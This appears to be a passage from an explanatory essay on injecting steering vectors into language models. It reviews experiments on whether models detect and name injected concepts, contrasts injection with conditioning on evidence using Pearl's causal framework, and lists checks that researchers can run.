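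Unlike Singh and colleagues, Zou and colleagues regard detecting an internal change as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, even if the mechanism is a form of anomaly detection. On either view, the experiments with positions are the best evidence that models can detect a change, because a model couldn't locate the change using only a bias toward "yes" or a general sense that something is odd.

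### Can the model name the concept?

Models name the injected concept much less reliably than they detect the injection. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen named the right concept in only 10.5 per cent of coherent answers after an injection at layer 65, which was close to its best layer for naming. For Llama, the figure was 4.5 per cent at layer 50. The scoring was generous, accepting "birds" for "sparrow".

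"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21 per cent of Llama's. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened without detecting what, and then fall back on common, concrete and pleasant words. They add that a model with access to the concept should make wrong guesses that are related to it, but their scoring counted related guesses as correct, which weakens this part of their argument.

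A model can also name the injected concept correctly without recognising anything. Suppose it has already written that the thought is about something and is about to name it. Normally, "apple" is 750 times as probable as "bread" as the next word. If injecting "bread" adds 5 to the log odds of "bread" over "apple", the model will choose "bread" in about one case in six, and if it adds 8, in about four cases in five. Stronger injections would therefore produce the right name more often, even though the model had no information about its own state beyond a tendency to say "bread".

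The timing of the answers fits this explanation. Qwen typically said "apple" about 12 words into its answer, while correct names came between 15 and 43 words in, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept far less often. Macar and colleagues found that resetting the gates in Gemma cut detection by three-quarters. When they made the model begin by saying it had detected a thought, the reset reduced correct naming only from 58 to 46 per cent.

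The strongest evidence that information about the concept survives comes from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who switched the injection off before asking Qwen which concept had been injected. Qwen chose from a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order, so a tendency to say the concept's name wouldn't help it choose the right number. With the best prompt, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, compared with 0 for guessing and 3.17 for perfect identification. Qwen identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

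The researchers estimated these choices from the model's activations near the end of the network, not from its actual answers, and the signal weakened in the last few layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the injected representation might have persisted and favoured the matching item on the list without the model recognising it as an injection.

Training can make models much better at naming injected concepts. Macar and colleagues describe work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa, who fine-tuned models to report injections. The best results were 95.5 per cent detection and 71.2 per cent correct naming on concepts outside the training data, with no false alarms. The information is evidently available in the activations, but such training may create a new ability instead of revealing an existing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a model trained this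 way to check that its test can detect accurate reports, which makes a negative result on other models more informative.

In November 2026, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* reported such a negative result for an injected representation of pain. The injection changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could read the pain state from the activations where the answer forms. The model could also learn to name it without error. But with one exception, an excess of 2.2 percentage points, no way of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls. A model can therefore have a representation that affects its behaviour and still fail to report it when asked.

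## How does injecting a representation differ from conditioning on evidence?

New evidence changes a language model's activations by changing the text it reads, while injecting a representation changes them directly and leaves the text the same. An injection can shift the model's answers much as evidence would, but it gives no information about what the text contains, and it may put the model into a state that no text would produce.

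### How close is the analogy?

A researcher with a Bayesian model specifies a prior, keeps the stimulus the same and calculates the response distribution, p(r | s, M). Injecting a vector into a language model is similar in that the researcher also fixes something inside the system, keeps the prompt the same and measures the probability of each answer. Over a limited range of injection strengths, the language model's average answers shift as they would after a change in the prior odds.

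An injection can be compared to evidence even though a researcher chooses it, because researchers also choose the evidence in psychology experiments. A psychologist who asks about a 50-year-old man has chosen the age and may never have met such a man. The Bayesian model still assumes that participants treat the age as an observation, as if they had met him by chance. Similarly, a researcher who injects a representation sets an activation, and the later layers could respond to it as they would if the text had caused it.

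### Seeing and setting

The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation around the difference between seeing a variable's value and setting it. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013), which dates from 1995, gives the example of a sprinkler. The season affects both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. If you see the sprinkler running, you can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained. If you are the one who turns it on, you can't infer either, although the pavement gets wet in both cases.

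Suppose 10 per cent of the prompts a language model receives concern the ocean, and one activation is high for 90 per cent of those prompts and 5 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 prompts, the activation is high for 90 about the ocean and 45 about something else. If a researcher observes that the activation is high, the probability that the prompt concerns the ocean is 90/135, or 67 per cent. If the researcher instead picks a prompt at random and makes the activation high by injection, the probability stays at 10 per cent, because the injection doesn't change the prompt.

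With t for the topic, a for the activation and r for the answer, the probability of all three together is

p(t, a, r) = p(t) p(a | t) p(r | a, t)

Conditioning on the activation means keeping only the cases with a high value of a and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Setting the activation, which Pearl writes as do(a), removes the middle factor, because the topic no longer determines the activation:

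p(t, r | do(a)) = p(t) p(r | a, t)

The difference between injecting and conditioning affects predictions about answers as well as topics. Suppose that when the activation is high, 90 per cent of the model's answers to ocean prompts mention the sea, as do 30 per cent of its answers to other prompts. Two-thirds of the prompts that naturally have a high activation are about the ocean, so 70 per cent of the answers to them mention the sea (two-thirds of 90 plus one-third of 30). When the activation is injected into random prompts, only one-tenth of which are about the ocean, the figure is 36 per cent (one-tenth of 90 plus nine-tenths of 30). A researcher who used the natural rate to predict the result of the injection would expect almost twice the true figure.

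Seeing the activation and setting it would give the same probabilities if the topic affected the answer only through this activation. At the opposite extreme, the activation has no effect on the answer. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof for a case of this kind, in which a common cause completely determines two variables that don't affect each other. If the topic completely determined both the activation and the answer, seeing a high activation would make an answer about the sea certain, but setting it high would leave the probability of that answer at 10 per cent. Language models usually fall between these extremes, since information about the prompt also reaches the answer through many other activations.

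An ordinary injection is also milder than an intervention in Pearl's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives the example of a gas grill whose flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. Setting the flame to low replaces the flame's equation with a fixed value, so turning the gas knob no longer affects it. Researchers who add a steering vector leave the original activations in place, so both the prompt and the vector affect the result.

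The distinction limits what the researcher can infer, but it doesn't prevent the injection from acting as evidence inside the network. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler running, and doesn't know that you turned it on, will still think the season is dry. Similarly, a high activation is 18 times as common with ocean prompts as with others. If the later layers have learned this and can't detect the injection, they may respond as if the prompt had a 67 per cent chance of concerning the ocean, while the researcher knows the chance is 10 per cent. (Some models can sometimes report an injection, so the later layers aren't always fooled completely.)

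### Can an injection create a state that no text produces?

Training shapes how a network responds to activations that text produces. If an injection creates activations that text does not produce, the network will still give an answer, but no conditional distribution in its training data determines what that answer should be. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their formula that steering without limit pushes activations outside the region where a concept's probability is defined.

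In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common intervention methods, including one based on the difference between two averages, move activations away from their natural distribution. Their simplest proof uses activations made up of two numbers. Suppose that natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even though each number is within its natural range.

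An activation outside the natural range can be harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of the two numbers, adding (1, −1) has no effect on it. But an unnatural activation can also trigger calculations that the network never performs on ordinary text. Grant and colleagues call such cases "pernicious" and point out that the harm depends on the researcher's claim. For example, a vector has to work through the network's usual route to support the claim that the network normally represents cheerfulness in this way, but not to support the claim that the vector makes the model more cheerful.

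*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation will almost never equal one that a prompt produces. A model with a limited prompt length has finitely many possible prompts, and each produces one exact list of numbers at a given point in the network. Lists of numbers can vary continuously, so the probability that an injection exactly matches one of these finitely many lists is zero.

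An exact match is too strict a standard, though. The proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce identical activations, so even a sentence and its paraphrase would fail this standard. The comparison with evidence depends on whether some prompt can produce activations close to those that injection produces, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

In their experiments, which are more informative, they tried to recover the prompt from the activations of three small models by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position until one matched. This worked for natural activations, but for steered activations the search failed at the first token for every model and prompt. The natural activations nearest to the steered ones usually came from the original prompt, which produces the unsteered answer. Filling the prompt with examples of the steered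 behaviour didn't help. Adding more examples made the answers more similar to the steered ones but moved the activations further from them. Other methods of searching for a matching prompt also failed.

Prompts and injections can produce similar behaviour through different internal states. But the experiments measured the distance between entire activation vectors, and some of that distance may lie in directions that don't affect later layers.

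### Does distance from natural activations matter?

A small distance doesn't guarantee that an injection works in the normal way. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. These extra calculations stayed inactive on every prompt they tested but could respond to interventions. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had depended on them. In one task, the model continued "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and a successful intervention changed the pronoun.

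On the pronoun task, distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether an intervention worked through a hidden pathway. Two standard measures placed hidden-pathway interventions further away than those that worked normally only 21 to 46 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Interventions that Liu and Chen had optimised to change the answer were especially likely to work through hidden pathways. When a pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range on the pronoun task, it supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 per cent of successful interventions.

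These pathways were artificial, so the experiment shows what can go wrong but not how often. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. The figure was about 30 per cent in one test of Qwen2.5-7B, but Liu and Chen had prevented the intervention in that test from using the directions that normally carry the information. Their method can also miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

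There is better evidence that natural activations are a useful guide to natural answers. Wurgaft and colleagues, who had found that a model's activations for the days of the week form a loop, compared two ways of moving activations from one day, month, letter or age to another. Following the curve of natural activations produced response distributions that were, on average, about 2.8 times closer to the model's ordinary ones than moving in a straight line did. They also started from a series of natural response distributions and searched for activations that would produce them. The activations they found lay much closer to the natural curve than a straight line did.

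For small injections, a straight line may approximate a curve well. On synthetic data, *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds that straight-line steering moves activations further from their natural range as its strength increases, and more so when the curve is sharper.

### Does a steering vector contain only one concept?

A researcher can change the prior in a Bayesian model while keeping the hypotheses, likelihood and response rule fixed. Injecting a steering vector changes thousands of numbers in a language model, and the vector includes everything that differed on average between the two sets of text used to make it. If the vector is made from cheerful stories set in summer and gloomy ones set in winter, it will also partly represent summer. The injection might therefore change how the model interprets the evidence or which word it tends to answer with, as well as the probability it assigns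 to the concept.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict whether a steering vector will work. Their best measure divides the vector's squared length by the total variance within the two sets of activations, so a higher value means that the sets are further apart relative to the scatter within each. The vector (2, −1) from the earlier example has a squared length of 5. If the variances of both numbers in both sets add up to 10, the measure is 0.5.

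Across six models and 38 datasets, this measure had a correlation of 0.76 with the vector's effect, which Bhattarai and Alhanai defined as the average rise in log odds per unit of injection strength. Braun and colleagues had found a similar relation in Llama 2. To investigate the reason, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. The measure had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction. Vectors may therefore fail because they have picked up other features of the data, though these correlations don't prove that this is the cause in real models.

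There is also more than one vector for the same behaviour. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions using seven types of prompt, such as those with added instructions or worked examples. The cosine similarity between these vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. With a few hundred examples, vectors from the same type of prompt had a similarity above 0.99, so chance differences between samples don't explain this range. Yet the seven types worked about equally well on average.

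If several nearly perpendicular changes to the activations have similar effects on the answers, it makes sense to describe those effects without referring to any one vector, for example as "a higher prior for this personality". But then no single vector can be called the network's prior. Even the vector for a single word depends on the researcher's choices. Lindsey's vector for "bread" was a contrast with requests about other words, so a different set of words would have given a somewhat different vector.

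### How much does behaviour reveal about activations?

Researchers normally fit Bayesian models of people to behaviour, hoping that it reflects something internal. With language models, they can check how far it does. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, gave eight language models word-association tasks that psychologists use with people, covering 5,000 nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

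In the forced-choice task, the model saw a word and picked the two most closely related words from a list of 16. In the free-association task, it saw a word and named five others. Schiekiera and colleagues counted two words as similar if the model responded to them in similar ways. They then checked whether the same pairs of words also had similar activations, and compared the result with other sources of similarity scores:

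| Source of the similarity scores | Correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
| Average of the other seven models' activations | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word representations | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |

The forced choices clearly reflect the activations, but a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. Much of the information they carry about the activations is also common to all language models. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted a model's activations from the other models and two older sets of word representations, adding that model's forced choices raised R² by only 0.022 on average, and adding its free associations raised it by 0.002.

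The type of question matters a great deal because free associations scatter over so many words that two related words may share few responses, while forced choices compare every word with the same set of alternatives. Even with a good task and hundreds of trials per word, behaviour shows a model's internal representations only roughly, so fitting a prior to a language model's answers is unlikely to identify which activations carry it. The study by Schiekiera and colleagues is also correlational. They suggest changing particular activations and checking whether the associations shift as predicted, which an injection experiment could do.

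### What would be the human counterpart of an injection?

Priming and brain stimulation are two candidates for a human counterpart to injecting a representation. In priming, an experimenter shows someone a stimulus that affects their response to the next one. For example, people recognise the word "butter" faster if they have just read "bread". The prime reaches the brain through the eyes, so in a Bayesian model it is part of the stimulus, and the resulting brain state is one that a stimulus can produce. Priming therefore corresponds to adding a word to a language model's prompt, even though the prime leaves the next word unchanged, just as an injection leaves the prompt unchanged.

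Brain stimulation is closer to injection. Surgeons sometimes apply a weak electric current to an awake patient's brain, which can make a hand move although the patient never decided to move it. The current bypasses the senses and may create a pattern of activity that no sight or sound would. Mishra and colleagues similarly compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by external stimulation.

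However, an electrode affects the cells near it whatever they represent, whereas researchers build a steering vector from the model's own activations for a concept. Researchers can also run the same model on the same prompt with and without the injection, while a patient remembers the previous trial. A closer human counterpart to steering would be to record someone's brain activity while they read about the ocean, then recreate that pattern while they read about something else. We could then ask, as we do with language models, whether the person's answers shift as if they had been given evidence about the ocean.

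### Does the mechanism have to match?

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that these differences don't matter, since Bayesian models of people usually don't specify the mechanism either. If injections and evidence shift answers as Bayes' rule predicts, the description is correct even if the two act on the network differently. Mishra and colleagues partly accept this. They call the Bayesian account "a useful abstraction" and deny only that steering and examples in a prompt are the same mechanism.

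The reply succeeds when the claim is about responses and the description predicts responses the researcher hasn't yet seen. Suppose a company wants to know how many examples of bad behaviour a prompt can contain before a steered model starts to copy them. If the log-odds formula predicts that number for new combinations of prompts and steering strengths, the company can use the formula without knowing how the steering vector works.

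The formula describes averages, so it is less successful when the claim is about individual answers. Bigelow and colleagues compare this to people, whose individual answers may be poor even when the average over a group, or over one person's repeated answers, is close to optimal. The comparison is fair, but it also means the average shift may not describe any single prompt.

The reply fails when someone uses an injection to draw conclusions about the mechanism or about what prompts can do. Bigelow and colleagues present their account as an explanation of representations as well as behaviour, but the evidence for the claim about representations is weaker. An injection at layer 12 may change a model's answers as a new prior would, but this does not show that the network stores a prior there or that users could produce the same behaviour with the right prompt. Mishra and colleagues warn against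 the second inference, particularly in safety testing, where a developer might overestimate the risk from people who have no access to the activations.

### Checks that researchers can run

The most direct way to test whether an injection acts like evidence is to compare it with a matched text prompt. The researcher finds a remark that, when added to the prompt, raises the average log odds by the same amount as the injection, say 1.5, then tests both on new questions. If the injection acts like the remark, the two should have similar effects on each question, and on prompts that already contain other evidence.

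Injecting random vectors of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all. If random vectors raise the log odds by 1 on average and the concept's vector raises the log odds by 1.5, most of the effect may have nothing to do with the concept. Researchers should try many random vectors, because any one of them could have an unusual effect.

Researchers can ask unrelated questions to check whether an injection makes the model favor certain answers in general, as in the tests of self-reports. If injecting "ocean" also raises the log odds of "yes" by 1.5 on a question about tax law, it has probably changed the model's tendency to answer "yes" rather than any belief about the ocean.

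Liu and Chen also offer a way to check whether an injection produces an answer by the model's normal route. They rerun the model with the injection but keep the units in later layers within the ranges seen on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. If the effect largely disappears, it depended on activity that doesn't normally accompany that answer. If it remains, the route may be normal, although an unusual combination of normal values could still go undetected.

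Finally, the researcher should repeat the tests at several strengths, including negative ones. If the injection acts as a change in the prior and a strength of 1 adds 1.5 to the log odds, then a strength of 2 should add 3 and a strength of −1 should subtract 1.5, whatever evidence the prompt contains. If a strength of 4 adds only 2, the injection is outside the range in which a change in the prior describes its effect well.
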